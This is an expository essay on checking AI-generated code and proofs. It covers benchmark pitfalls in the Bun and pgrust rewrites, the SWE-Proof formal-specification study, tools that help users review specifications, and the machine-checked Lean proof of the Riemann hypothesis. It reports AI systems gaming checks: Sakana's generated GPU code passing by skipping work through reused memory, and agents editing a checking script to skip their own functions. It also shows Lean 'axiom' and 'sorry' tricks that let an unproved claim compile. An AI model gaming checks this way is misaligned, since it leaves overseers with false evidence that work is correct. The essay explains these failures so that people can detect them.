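A claim that a program is fast needs a baseline, usually the previous version or an established competitor, run on the same machine with comparable settings. The workload should resemble what users do. Programs often run slowly at first, while they load data from disk into memory, so the tester either discards the first runs or reports them separately. Other programs on the machine also disturb the timing, so the tester should repeat each measurement and report the spread as well as the average. The tester also has to confirm that both programs did the same work.

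Readers also need enough detail to repeat the test. ClickHouse's *PostgresBench*, a benchmark for hosted versions of the database PostgreSQL, uses the same infrastructure for all services, publishes every setting and lets anyone dispute a result. It is useful that outsiders can rerun the benchmark because ClickHouse, a database company, has an interest in the rankings.

Even an open benchmark leaves choices to whoever runs it. In *Lies, Damn Lies and Database Benchmarks*, Pechkurov adjusted one thing at a time in the setup of ClickBench, ClickHouse's benchmark for analytical databases. Each adjustment was fair, but the rankings changed. Pechkurov works for QuestDB, another database vendor.

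### Bun's before-and-after figures

Sumner reported that Bun became 2% to 5% faster when it moved from Zig to Rust. The comparison has a good baseline, the last Zig version on the same type of machine, and covers eight workloads. Five measure how many requests a web server can answer per second. With Bun's own server, throughput rose from 169,600 to 177,700, or 4.8%. The other three measure how long real build tools take, and one of these times fell from 13.62 seconds to 13.03.

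The server figures are averages of three rounds, reported without their spread. An average of about 169,600 could come from rounds of 163,000, 170,000 and 176,000, in which case a gain of 8,100 might be noise. If the three rounds were within a few hundred of each other, the gain would be clear. All eight results, across different workloads, favoured the new version. The chance of that would be 1 in 256 if the two versions were equally fast and the results independent. They aren't fully independent, because anything that disturbed one version's runs could have affected several results at once. It still seems likely that the new version was slightly faster on that machine.

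The servers in the test only returned a "hello world" message. A real server usually spends much of its time on database queries and the application's own code, so a 4.8% gain in Bun's part of the work could be too small to notice. A more realistic measurement comes from Claude Code, whose median startup time on users' Linux machines fell 10%, from 517 to 464 milliseconds, with the first release on the Rust version of Bun. But that release may have contained other changes.

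It is also unclear how much of the gain came from Rust. Sumner attributes it to link-time optimisation across Rust and C++, in which the compiler improves the program as a whole while joining its parts. *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?* (Feng, 2026) reports that Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, objected that Zig already supported this. If Kelley is right, the team might have gained as much by changing how it compiled and linked the old version. Because the figures compare two releases of Bun, they don't isolate the effect of the language.

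The memory figures are much stronger evidence. The Bun team bundled the same project of 60 modules over and over in one process and recorded how much memory the process used:

| Builds | Last Zig version (MB) | Rust version (MB) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,914 | 526 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 3,506 | 586 | 6.0 |
| 1,500 | 5,097 | 608 | 8.4 |
| 2,000 | 6,745 | 609 | 11.1 |

These four rows show whether memory use keeps growing as builds are repeated. The old version used about 3.2 MB more with every build, with no sign of leveling off. The new version's memory use rose by 1 MB in total over the last 500 builds. Noise can't plausibly explain that pattern, so the leak was real and the new version fixed it, at least for this workload.

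After 2,000 builds, the old version used 11 times as much memory as the new one. As with SQLite, the ratio depends on when the measurement stopped. It was 3.6 after 500 builds and would be about 22 after 4,000 if both trends continued. A better summary is that the old version leaks 3.2 MB per build, while the new one levels off at around 600 MB.

The language played a more direct role here, though it wasn't the only factor. The team had already written a fix for the leak in Zig but didn't merge it, because without automatic cleanup it was harder to be confident that the code released everything exactly once.

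### Fast because the work was missing

It is easy to make a program fast if it doesn't have to produce correct results. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write code for graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models. Sakana reported that some common operations ran 10 to 100 times as fast as in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Within days, outside programmers reran some of the code and found it was wrong, or slower than the original. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a weakness in the evaluation program that let some of the code avoid the correctness check, and said it would correct its results.

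Reused memory is one way such a check can fail. Suppose the evaluation program runs the trusted version to get the right answer, then releases the memory that held it. The generated code requests memory for its own answer and happens to get the same block. If the code then does nothing, the right answer is still there, so the comparison succeeds and the code gets an excellent time.

The system kept whatever scored well, so it was likely to find any gap in the check eventually. GenProg deleted features for the same reason. Scoring code on speed makes the problem worse, because code that skips work runs faster and scores higher, while a test suite gives no extra credit for skipping it. The error would have been harder to miss if the tester had filled the output memory with nonsense before each run, used new inputs every time, and run the generated code before the trusted version. An implausible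 result is also a reason to look again. Programmers have spent years tuning PyTorch's common operations, so a hundredfold gain on one of them is more likely to be a measurement error than a real improvement.

Fast and slow versions of a program can both be legitimate, so somebody has to decide how much difference in speed to allow. *Rebuilding Postgres for 300x faster analytics* times several versions of a small program that adds up the numbers from 1 to 500 million. The simplest version, which handles one row at a time through a general-purpose interface, takes 1.3 seconds. Handling rows in batches of 1,024 reduces that to 480 milliseconds, and merging the reading and adding steps reduces it to 358 milliseconds. Using processor instructions that add several numbers at once reduces it to 135 milliseconds.

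That last step changes the order of the additions, which can slightly change the total because the computer rounds after each one. The total here is about 125 quadrillion, and the number format in the example can represent every whole number only up to about 9 quadrillion. A test that required an exact match could therefore reject a sound optimisation, while a test with a generous tolerance could accept a version that skipped a few rows.

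### PostgreSQL and the safe disk write

The small program illustrates techniques from pgrust, a Rust version of PostgreSQL. PostgreSQL is one of the most widely used databases. Unlike SQLite, it runs as a separate server that many users can connect to at once. Michael Malis, who once managed a very large PostgreSQL installation, began pgrust in April 2026. Feng, who founded the PostgreSQL distribution Pigsty, traced what happened.

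Malis first asked OpenAI's Codex to write the database from scratch. After two weeks it had 250,000 lines and passed about a third of PostgreSQL's regression tests. With up to 20 agents in parallel, it reached 96% in early May, but Malis abandoned that version in June. The second attempt began with a tool that mechanically translates C into Rust. Its output was full of `unsafe` code but ran the tests successfully, and Claude then rewrote it piece by piece. This took 13 days and produced 2.4 million lines, which passed all 46,066 queries in the core regression suite. Feng compared 18 of the test files with PostgreSQL's own and found them identical, so the score appears genuine.

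In July, pgrust's README also claimed that an unreleased version was 50% faster than PostgreSQL on TPC-C, a benchmark that simulates a business processing orders. The developer of another PostgreSQL tool asked on Hacker News whether `fsync` had been enabled.

The question matters because a database has to wait for the disk to ensure that a confirmed transaction will survive a power cut. If a single user's transactions each need 2.6 milliseconds of work followed by a wait of 1.3 milliseconds, as in the `fdatasync` measurement above, skipping the wait cuts the time per transaction from 3.9 milliseconds to 2.6. The database then completes 50% more transactions per second with no improvement to its code. The saving may be smaller in a busy database, where several transactions can share one wait.

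The 2.6 milliseconds is an invented figure, chosen to make the gain match pgrust's 50%. No public record shows that Malis had turned `fsync` off for the benchmark.

Malis attributed the gain to processing rows in batches and fetching data earlier. Feng found that the public script for the regression tests starts the server with `fsync` disabled, but that is normal for such tests because nobody needs the data afterwards. *Rebuilding Postgres for 300x faster analytics*, a later post about version 0.2 on Malis's site, reports a 30% gain on transactions and doesn't mention `fsync`.

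The regression tests can't show whether confirmed transactions survive a power failure, because a database that never waits for the disk returns the same results as one that does until the power fails. Testing this requires cutting the power, or simulating a cut, at many different moments and checking that every confirmed transaction is still there afterwards. Even that can miss problems. Feng recalls that in 2018 PostgreSQL's developers discovered they had misunderstood for 20 years how Linux reports a failed `fsync`.

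The claim that pgrust is 300 times as fast on analytical queries comes from ClickBench, whose queries summarise large amounts of data and hardly write anything, so `fsync` should make little difference. But pgrust's analytical version also stores data by column instead of by row and divides queries among processors differently. Feng points out that PostgreSQL extensions with a similar design are also hundreds of times as fast as the standard version. The gain is therefore plausible, but it comes mostly from the different design and is little evidence about the effect of translating C into Rust.

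pgrust also had functional bugs despite passing the regression suite. Malis later said that proofs and differential testing had covered about 15% of the program and found around 100 bugs in pgrust and about 20 in PostgreSQL itself.

### Whether slow code is wrong

Nobody seems to have told the agents that rewrote SQLite how fast a lookup had to be. One could argue that they met their specification and that the complaint about speed came afterwards. SQL defines which rows a query returns, not how long the database may take to find them. On this view, the rewrite was correct but slow, much as Claude's C compiler can translate a program correctly into inefficient machine code.

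That argument is reasonable for modest differences. If the rewrite had taken twice as long as SQLite, some users would have accepted the delay in return for Rust's memory safety, and that would have been their decision to make. Scanning a table can also be reasonable. *You Don't Always Need Indexes* recommends starting with simple scans unless the data will reach hundreds of millions of records, and notes that when searches are rare, an index can take more work to maintain than it saves.

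But a developer who chooses to do without an index does so for a particular set of data. The rewrite's users had chosen to have one by declaring a primary key, and the database ignored it when searching. A request to replace SQLite also implies many unwritten requirements, because people choose a database largely to find one row among millions quickly. Two sensible people could disagree about what the manager wanted for the shop's $100 order, but it is hard to imagine a customer who wanted every lookup to read the whole table.

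Slow code can also cause outright failures. Many programs cancel a query after a set time, often 30 seconds. If a scan takes 0.002 milliseconds per row, as in the invented example, a lookup reaches that limit at about 15 million rows. Once the table grows beyond that, users see an error message instead of a slow answer, although the code hasn't changed since it passed its tests.

So it seems best to treat how an operation's running time grows with the amount of data as part of correctness, and to let the program's users judge other differences in speed. A team can test for this growth without agreeing on a time limit. The test only has to fail if a lookup takes nearly twice as long when the table doubles in size.

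A speed target needs more care, especially when an agent pursues it. If a developer told an agent to make the rewrite's insertions as fast as possible, one of the easiest ways would be to remove the `fsync` call. The benchmark would improve and every functional test would still pass.

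## SWE-Proof: patches proved against a formal specification

A proof can cover every input to a program, but someone must first write down, in a mathematical language, what the program must do. *SWE-Proof* did this for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In September 2026, its researchers, from Amazon and three American universities, used the specifications to find what the benchmark's hidden tests had missed and to test whether a model writes better patches when it has to prove them correct.

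### A box around every point

A formal specification of a function usually has a precondition, which describes the inputs the function must handle, and a postcondition, which describes what must be true of its output. A proof shows that every input allowed by the precondition leads to an output that meets the postcondition. A proof checker then confirms that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic.

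One task concerns Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In one style of histogram, the axis was too short and cut off part of the chart, because Matplotlib calculated the chart's size from a simplified list of its points. The corrected function must find the bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains every point. For the points (0, 0), (1, 5) and (2, 3), the box runs from 0 to 2 across and from 0 to 5 up. If the simplified list leaves out the middle point, the top of the box drops to 3 and cuts off the peak.

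The specification has no precondition, because the function must work for any list of points. The postcondition has these clauses:

- if the function returns no box, the list is empty
- if it returns a box, the list is not empty
- every point lies inside the box
- at least one point touches each of the four sides

Removing a clause usually lets a wrong program through. Each program below breaks one clause and satisfies all the others:

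| Clause it breaks | Wrong program | Its answer for the three points |
|---|---|---|
| No box only for an empty list | Never returns a box | No box |
| Every point is inside | Draws the box around the first point only | 0 to 0 across, 0 to 0 up |
| A point touches the left side | Moves the left side out by 1 | −1 to 2 across, 0 to 5 up |
| A point touches the right side | Moves the right side out by 1 | 0 to 3 across, 0 to 5 up |
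| A point touches the bottom | Moves the bottom down by 1 | 0 to 2 across, −1 to 5 up |
| A point touches the top | Moves the top up by 1 | 0 to 2 across, 0 to 6 up |

The exception is the clause that the list is not empty. The other clauses already imply it, because a point can't touch the left side unless the list contains a point.

The program that the researchers verified starts with a box around the first point and widens it as it reads the others. One way to prove the program correct is to show that the box is correct after every step. It is correct after the first point. Suppose it is correct after some number of points, and the program reads another. If the new point is inside the box, nothing needs to change. If it lies beyond the right side, the program moves that side out just far enough to touch it, and the earlier points are still inside. The other sides work the same way. The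 box is therefore correct at the end, however long the list is.

A badly chosen precondition can allow a proof that a wrong program is correct. The faulty leap-year function, which tests only whether 4 divides the year, can be proved correct if the precondition excludes years ending in 00.

### Assumptions about unchanged code

The bounding-box function gets its points from another Matplotlib function, which the patch doesn't change. Proving that function correct, along with everything it calls, would take far too much work. The specification instead assumes without proof, as an axiom, that the other function returns all the original points, in order, when simplification is off. If the real function sometimes dropped a point, the proof would still be valid, but the chart could be wrong. The C compiler CompCert had a similar problem when its formal description of the processor left out a limit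 on the size of a number.

The researchers had a model draft each axiom, then ran the real function on random inputs and on cases chosen by a model. If any output contradicted the axiom, the model had to revise it. No output contradicted the final axioms in 25.7 million recorded checks. An axiom may assume less than the real function guarantees, as long as the proof still works. For example, the axiom for a Django function that deletes a database row doesn't specify when the database may refuse, so the proof has to hold whether it refuses or not.

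The number of axioms depends on the language. The researchers prepared each of the 500 tasks in three languages. Nagini checks Python code annotated with preconditions and postconditions, Velvet is a small programming language inside Lean, and the third version uses Lean directly. The Nagini versions needed 264 axioms in total, the Velvet versions 80 and the Lean versions 3. In Lean, one can often define the unchanged function completely or prove the result for every function that could take its place.

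A model that could see the reference patch and the hidden tests wrote the specifications. Each specification then had to reject the original faulty code. In mutation testing, the specifications rejected 99% of the altered programs. Other models tried to write wrong programs that the specifications would accept.

Most of these specifications describe only the values a function computes, so a program could satisfy them and still be as slow as the SQLite rewrite. A specification can also limit how much work the program does, but someone has to think of including that limit. In one Django task, for example, the Nagini version allows the program to send the database only one deletion command.

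### Counterexamples to patches that had passed

In the experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was given only the issue and the code, and its patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the 500 tasks. A model then searched for counterexamples to each passing patch by writing new tests. A test counted only if Claude's patch failed it and the reference patch passed it. The search found no counterexample to the patches for 58.2% of the tasks.

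*SWE-Proof* gives the difference, 26.8%, as the share of passing patches that the search overturned. It is actually a share of all 500 tasks:

85.0 − 58.2 = 26.8 percentage points of all tasks

26.8 / 85.0 = 31.5% of the passing patches

The search overturned 134 of 425 passing patches (32%). One appendix describes this search as not yet run, but another lists it as complete, so the first description is probably left over from an earlier draft. A similar search on patches by agents that had first written requirements in English also overturned 32%, which makes the result more credible.

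However, a difference from the reference patch isn't always a fault, because the request may leave the choice open. The PatchDiff audit often could not determine whether a difference was a fault. As a safeguard, the search for counterexamples discarded any test of something the task didn't require. But it judged what the task required by the formal specification, which a model had written with the reference patch in view. Where the issue doesn't specify a behavior, the specification has probably adopted whatever the patch does.

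In one task, the specification contradicts the issue. A scikit-learn function returns a list of thresholds, and the issue proposes capping them at 1. The reference patch instead makes the first threshold infinite, and the hidden test requires that. The specification therefore has to require infinity too, although the issue never mentions it. An agent that followed the issue's suggestion would violate the specification.

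The researchers also ran the experiment on 242 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Of all the patches, 61.2% passed the tests, but only 17.4% also survived the search, which overturned nearly 72% of the passing patches. The reference patches for Pro change about ten times as many lines as those for Verified, but the issues are about the same length. The issues therefore leave much more of the behaviour unspecified, so patches can differ in more harmless ways as well as contain more faults.

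So users would probably consider fewer than 31.5% of passing patches wrong on Verified, and well under 72% on Pro. Any faults that the search missed would raise both figures.

### What a correct specification was worth

The researchers then gave Opus 4.8 a verifier, a tool that checks whether a program meets a specification. In some runs it also received the correct specification, and in others it had to write its own. The table shows the percentage of the 500 tasks it solved:

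| Conditions | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue and code only (one run for all three) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Writes its own specification | 85.6 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Receives a correct specification | 96.2 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| Receives a correct specification and must also prove its code | 95.0 | 94.0 | 93.6 |

Giving the model a correct specification raised the average to 95.1%, but having it write its own specification did not help. Also requiring a proof made little difference, so proving code was not the main difficulty for this model.

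Part of the gain came from the specification showing which functions need to change. When the researchers gave the model only those locations, it solved 88.2% of the tasks in the main results, but an average of 92.3% over four runs in an appendix. The rest of the specification therefore added between 4 and 7 points. For fixes that changed more than one file, the locations alone accounted for the whole gain.

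Another part probably came from information about intent. The correct specifications drew on the reference patch and hidden tests, so they could include requirements that the issue had left out. Such information can help even when it isn't formal. When the researchers supplied the requirements in structured English, the model passed the tests on 97.8% of the tasks, more than with any of the formal versions.

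*SWE-Proof* concludes that only formal specifications close the gap left by the tests. With the English requirements, the pass rate fell from 97.8% to 80.0% after a search for counterexamples, whereas requiring a proof lowered the average pass rate for the formal versions by only 0.9 points. But the two drops come from different checks, and the researchers acknowledge in an appendix that they never ran the counterexample search on patches that came with a proof. The experiment shows that a correct specification helps, but not how much of the benefit depends on writing it in a formal language.

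The benefit also disappeared on the larger tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, the model solved 56% to 60% of the tasks with a correct formal specification and 61.2% without one. The benchmark's reference patches changed nine functions on average, but a typical specification described only one, so the specification may have drawn the model's attention away from the others.

### Specifications that the model wrote itself

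When Opus 4.8 had to produce a specification, a proved program and a patch, it usually started with the patch. In about three quarters of the runs with Nagini, it edited the project's code before it had a program that the verifier accepted. So its specification could easily describe what the patch already did, just as a test written after the code can copy the code's mistakes.

In a separate experiment, the model wrote a specification and a program that provably met it, but no patch. In each Nagini run, it completed the proof on at least 499 of the 500 tasks. Three language models acting as auditors then voted on whether the specification had five properties, and it passed if a majority accepted all five. The pass rate was 46.0% with Nagini, 60.0% with Velvet and 61.4% with Lean.

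| Property | What it requires | Example of a failure | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissible | The precondition allows every input that correct code handles | A leap-year specification that excludes years ending in 00 | 3.1% |
| Sound | Correct code meets the specification | One that makes 1900 a leap year | 13.1% |
| Complete | Faulty code doesn't meet it | A bounding box whose sides need not touch any point | 3.9% |
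| Sound axioms | The assumptions about unchanged code are true | Assuming that a function keeps every point when it drops some | 1.9% |
| Faithful | It covers all the behaviour that the request calls for | Covering only one of two functions that need to change | 42.5% |

Suppose the shop wants its 10% discount to appear both at the checkout and on invoices. A model could specify the checkout correctly and prove that the code meets that specification, but leave out the invoices. The proof would be valid and all its assumptions true, but customers would receive invoices for the full price.

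Faithfulness probably fails most often because the verifier can't detect an omission. When the program breaks a clause, the verifier reports it and the model can try again, but a clause missing from the specification triggers no report and may even make the proof easier. Fixes spread across several files offer more opportunities to leave something out. Over four runs with Nagini, the auditors accepted 52.5% of the specifications for single-file fixes, but only 32.0% of those for multi-file fixes.

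Missing functions can't be the whole explanation, because the auditors also rejected about 47% of the model's specifications for tasks where the researchers' own specification covered only one function. Every specification that failed on completeness also failed on faithfulness, which suggests that the auditors applied the term broadly, to any poor reading of the issue. Chance also affected the results. Of the 500 tasks, the model passed the audit in all four runs on 118, in none on 139, and in some but not all on the other 243.

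Whether a specification passes this audit helps predict whether its patch will pass the hidden tests. In the Nagini runs where the model wrote both, the patch failed those tests 2.1% of the time when the specification had passed the audit and 22.3% of the time when it hadn't. The auditors had not seen the patches or their test results. Like successful compilation, having a proof could not distinguish good patches from bad ones, because the model had to supply a proof with every submission.

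### Three boundaries of the guarantee

*SWE-Proof* identifies three places where the guarantee depends on something that nobody has proved:

- the specification has to match what people intended
- each axiom has to match the unchanged function it describes
- the program in the proof has to match the patch that users will run

The last boundary exists because the proof concerns a separate program. In the Matplotlib example, that program is written in Lean and uses exact fractions. Python uses floating-point numbers, which include the value "not a number", and any greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. If somebody translated the Lean loop directly into Python and the first point had this value as a coordinate, the box would never grow in that direction. No fraction behaves like this, so the Lean proof doesn't cover the case.

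The researchers ran their own programs and the patched code on about 130 million generated inputs to check that they matched, and found no disagreement. For Velvet and Lean, the comparison used a model-written Python translation, a step the researchers call the weakest link. For Opus 4.8's submissions, three model judges decided whether the proved program and the patch did the same thing, and they rejected only 24 of 4,987.

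Much of the evidence therefore depends on language models, which wrote the specifications, attacked them, searched for counterexamples and audited the results. The auditors could run programs through the verifier and try out axioms on the real code, so anyone can recheck their counterexamples. A verdict that nothing is wrong is harder to recheck, because the auditors may all have missed the same flaw. In the audit of self-written specifications with Nagini, the three auditors disagreed on about 18%. A stronger model's votes on a related set agreed more closely, but models often share mistakes. The researchers inspected some of the tasks by hand and found them correct, but the set was too large to check in full.

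### Asking the person who wants the program

No proof can show that a specification matches what the user wanted. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can judge this. His example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or to drop every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A model could write a precise specification for either reading and prove that its code satisfies that specification.

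Even experts can overlook a gap in a formal specification. Lahiri describes a specification for a function that lists the elements two arrays have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both arrays, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had rated it as strong. But an empty result always satisfies it, because no clause requires the result to include the shared elements. An automatic check can find such gaps by taking an example with a known answer, changing the answer, and testing whether the specification still accepts it. For the arrays [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the answer is [2, 3]. If the specification also accepts an empty list, it is incomplete.

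This check needs examples that somebody knows to be right. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri developed with colleagues, gets them from the user. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, explain how it works:

1. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail.
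4. The user decides whether the expected answer in that test is right.
5. TiCoder discards the programs that disagree with the user, and repeats the process if necessary.

TiCoder ranks the tests by dividing the size of the smaller group by that of the larger. With five programs, a test that two pass and three fail scores 2/3, while one that all five pass scores 0. If the programs for the shop's discount differed only in using `>` or `>=`, orders of $50 and $150 would score 0. An order of exactly $100 would score higher, so TiCoder would ask about that one.

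Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 people, six from industry and nine from academia. (Lahiri calls them all professional developers.) Each person did three small tasks, one without TiCoder and one with each of two versions of it. Each task was to find the correct program among five candidates, if it was still there. They succeeded 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% when TiCoder asked them to accept or reject tests. They succeeded 64% of the time when they had to supply the expected output themselves, which was not significantly better than without TiCoder.

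The participants' mistakes help to explain the difference. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. It seems easier to recognise a correct answer than to produce one. But Fakhoury and colleagues point out that some people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had suggested it. Such an error is serious because TiCoder then discards every correct program.

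More recent work has users check the whole program instead of single examples. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, 2026) translate generated code into plain English, mostly by fixed rules so that the description can't gloss over what the code does. A model compares the description with the request and highlights lines that may not match. The user confirms or corrects those lines, and a tool then searches for inputs on which the code breaks the properties the user approved.

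Before building the system, Yuan and colleagues studied about 400 faults in code by Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. More than 80% were visible in the English description. Of those, 44% to 47% arose because the request left something out and the model filled the gap with a plausible guess. The system raised the share of correct programs from 29–73% to 65–94%, depending on the model and benchmark.

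Most of those results came from simulated users, which were language models that could see the correct solution. The trial with real people had only eight participants, half of them with little programming experience. The number of questions could also be a problem. With GPT-5.4, the system asked roughly 9 questions per task on general programming problems but 86 on complex finance problems. A user who hurries through 86 questions may approve a wrong requirement, and the tool will then check the code against that requirement.

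Systems from October 2026 try to ask better questions. *CONTRA* (2026) generates programs for the different possible answers to a question, and asks the user only if those programs behave differently. With four models, it was better than the other methods tested at asking necessary questions without adding unnecessary ones. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), agents question a client before they write any code. They are instructed to treat the existing program's behaviour as evidence of what the client wants, but not as proof. This advice would have been useful for the ports, where the old program sometimes contained faults that nobody wanted to keep.

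The client in *SWE-Clar* is simulated too, so it can look up the answer. A real client, such as the shop's manager, would first have to decide whether an order of exactly $100 qualifies.

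## The Riemann hypothesis in Lean: a proof too long to read

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians agree on what it says, so nobody has to clarify it with a client as they might a software requirement. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. Maier points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that there was no paper, only a four-page note and source code in Lean. The code has about 17 million lines, and one person reading 500 lines an hour would need about 17 years to read it. The Lean community certified the proof as correct the day after its release.

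### A theorem as a type

Lean is a programming language as well as a proof checker, and its types can express far more than Rust's. The type of the leap-year function says only that it turns a whole number into true or false. In Lean, a whole mathematical statement can be a type, and a proof is an expression of that type. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of a real number ρ. Just as ρ has the type "real number", a proof that ρ is less than 1 has the type ρ < 1. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

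```lean
theorem swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces two natural numbers and, after the second colon, states the claim. The second line proves it by applying `Nat.add_comm`, a theorem from Lean's library, to `a` and `b`. The resulting expression has the type `a + b = b + a`, as the first line requires, so the code compiles. If the end of the statement were changed to `b + b`, Lean would reject the proof because the types would no longer match. The theorem covers every pair of natural numbers, although Lean never adds any two of them.

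People usually write longer proofs as a series of commands, which Lean turns into one expression. A small program called the kernel then checks that expression. The check doesn't depend on how the expression was produced, so a model can try thousands of bad proofs before it finds one that the kernel accepts. Repeated attempts like these weaken the evidence from a test suite, because the model may arrive at code that passes the tests but fails on other inputs, whereas the kernel's check has no untested inputs.

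### Compiling without proving anything

Even in Lean, successful compilation is not quite enough. These two lines compile without a warning:

```lean
axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis
theorem done : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut
```

The first line assumes the hypothesis and the second uses the assumption to "prove" it. Such an axiom would be easy to hide in a library of 17 million lines, but Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Most proofs need at most three standard axioms, all of which mathematicians use routinely. *Learn then Bet* (2026), a paper with its own Lean proofs, explains them. One treats equivalent statements as equal, another lets a proof pick an element from any type that has one, and the third treats related objects as equal after a proof has grouped them together.

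An author can also leave a gap by writing `sorry` where a proof should be. This resembles the stubs in the Bun port, because the rest of the code can use the theorem as if it were proved. Lean warns about the gap and adds a special axiom to the list, so the same command reveals both tricks.

The remaining danger is that the proof is valid but proves a different statement. For example, the library could define its own, easier `RiemannHypothesis` and prove that. A tool called Comparator guards against this. Someone writes a short "challenge" file containing the intended statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and Comparator checks that the library proves the same statement with the same definitions.

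### What the community checked

Eight days before the announcement, Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which set out four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) used them as its criteria: the statement is correct, the library compiles, the library proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same raw proof.

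Two mathematicians published detailed records of their checks: Andrew Sutherland of MIT in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The library proves five theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis for a wider family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The table combines the main results from both records.

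| Check | Fault it could reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | A broken or missing part | No errors |
| List the axioms behind the five theorems | A hidden assumption or a `sorry` | Only the three standard axioms |
| Run every compiled file through the kernel again | A step that had bypassed the kernel | Kernel accepted all files |
| Run independent checkers | A fault in Lean's own kernel | All accepted the proof |
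| Compare Mathlib's files with the official copies | Altered definitions under an unchanged statement | Identical |
| Compare the five statements with the challenge file | A proof of a different theorem | All five matched |

Mathlib is Lean's community library of mathematics, and the only library that Alpöge's code uses directly.

Compiling Lean code can run other code, so Xena recommends doing it in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the computer. To remove this risk from the final checks, the community exported the proof as 61.6 gigabytes of plain data and ran the checkers on that. One checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64.

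The checker lean4lean at first reached its default step limit on five files, but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two other checkers declined the proof because they didn't support one kind of type in it. Neither result was evidence of a mistake in the proof.

The checkers are ordinary programs, and their results don't depend on who starts them. Sutherland and Rubinstein could therefore use Claude Code to run their checks without making them circular, even though Claude helped to find the proof. Both also published enough for anybody to repeat the work without Claude.

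### Faults in proof checkers

A kernel is software, so it can have bugs. The serious kind is a soundness bug, which lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. A single false statement makes every other statement provable, because anything follows from a contradiction. Lean's developers published a post-mortem on such a bug in August 2026.

It was one of several. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike that year in bugs in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner, who wrote con-leche, has not seen an agent try this unless asked. But agents did edit the checking script in Heumann's project to make it skip their functions, so the worry seems reasonable.

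The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. A false proof would then have to exploit a fault in every checker. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests some caution, since programmers working separately often made the same mistakes on the hardest parts of the problem. Lean has hard parts too. Breitner mentions one family of types whose implementation needs fiddly bookkeeping, and he thinks bugs may have been more likely there. All the checkers also follow the same logic, so a flaw in that logic would affect them all.

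A checker with its own correctness proof deals with both problems. Breitner first tried to build one that would justify each step in set theory as it ran, but this took too much extra work to be practical. Con-leche instead comes with a proof that the checker itself can never accept a proof of a false statement, as does a related checker, con-ron. The guarantee holds if set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is free of contradictions. CompCert applies much the same idea to compiling.

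Both checkers accepted the Riemann proof. Some risk remains, for example from faulty hardware or a bug in the compiler that built the checkers, but it is far smaller than the risk that a few human referees would miss a mistake in a very long proof.

### The two lines that people had to read

None of these checkers can tell whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. People had to read that part. It takes up two lines in Mathlib, spread out here with a comment after each clause:

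```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ)                           -- take any complex number s
    (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)           -- suppose that zeta is zero there
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))  -- suppose that s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on
    (_ : s ≠ 1),                      -- suppose that s is not 1
    s.re = 1 / 2                      -- then the real part of s is one half
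```

It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number *s*, a number with a real and an imaginary part. When the real part is greater than 1, zeta is an infinite sum:

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

There is exactly one smooth way (in the sense of complex calculus) to extend this function to all other complex numbers except 1. The points where the extended function equals zero determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out.

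`Prop` marks the definition as a statement, which may be true or false. The symbol ∀ means "for every", and ¬∃ means "there is no".

The third clause excludes the "trivial" zeros, which mathematicians have understood since Riemann's time. Their real parts are −2, −4 and so on, so without this clause the statement would be false. Natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so the clause adds 1 to make the sequence begin at −2.

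The statement excludes 1 for a more technical reason. The sum grows without limit as *s* approaches 1, so ordinary mathematics leaves zeta undefined there. Lean requires a function to have a value for every input, and Mathlib's definition gives about −0.98 at 1. Since that isn't zero, the clause doesn't affect whether the statement is true, but it saves readers from looking up an arbitrary value.

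`1 / 2` equals one half here because the real part of *s* is a real number, so Lean uses ordinary division. If Lean were dividing natural numbers, it would round down to 0.

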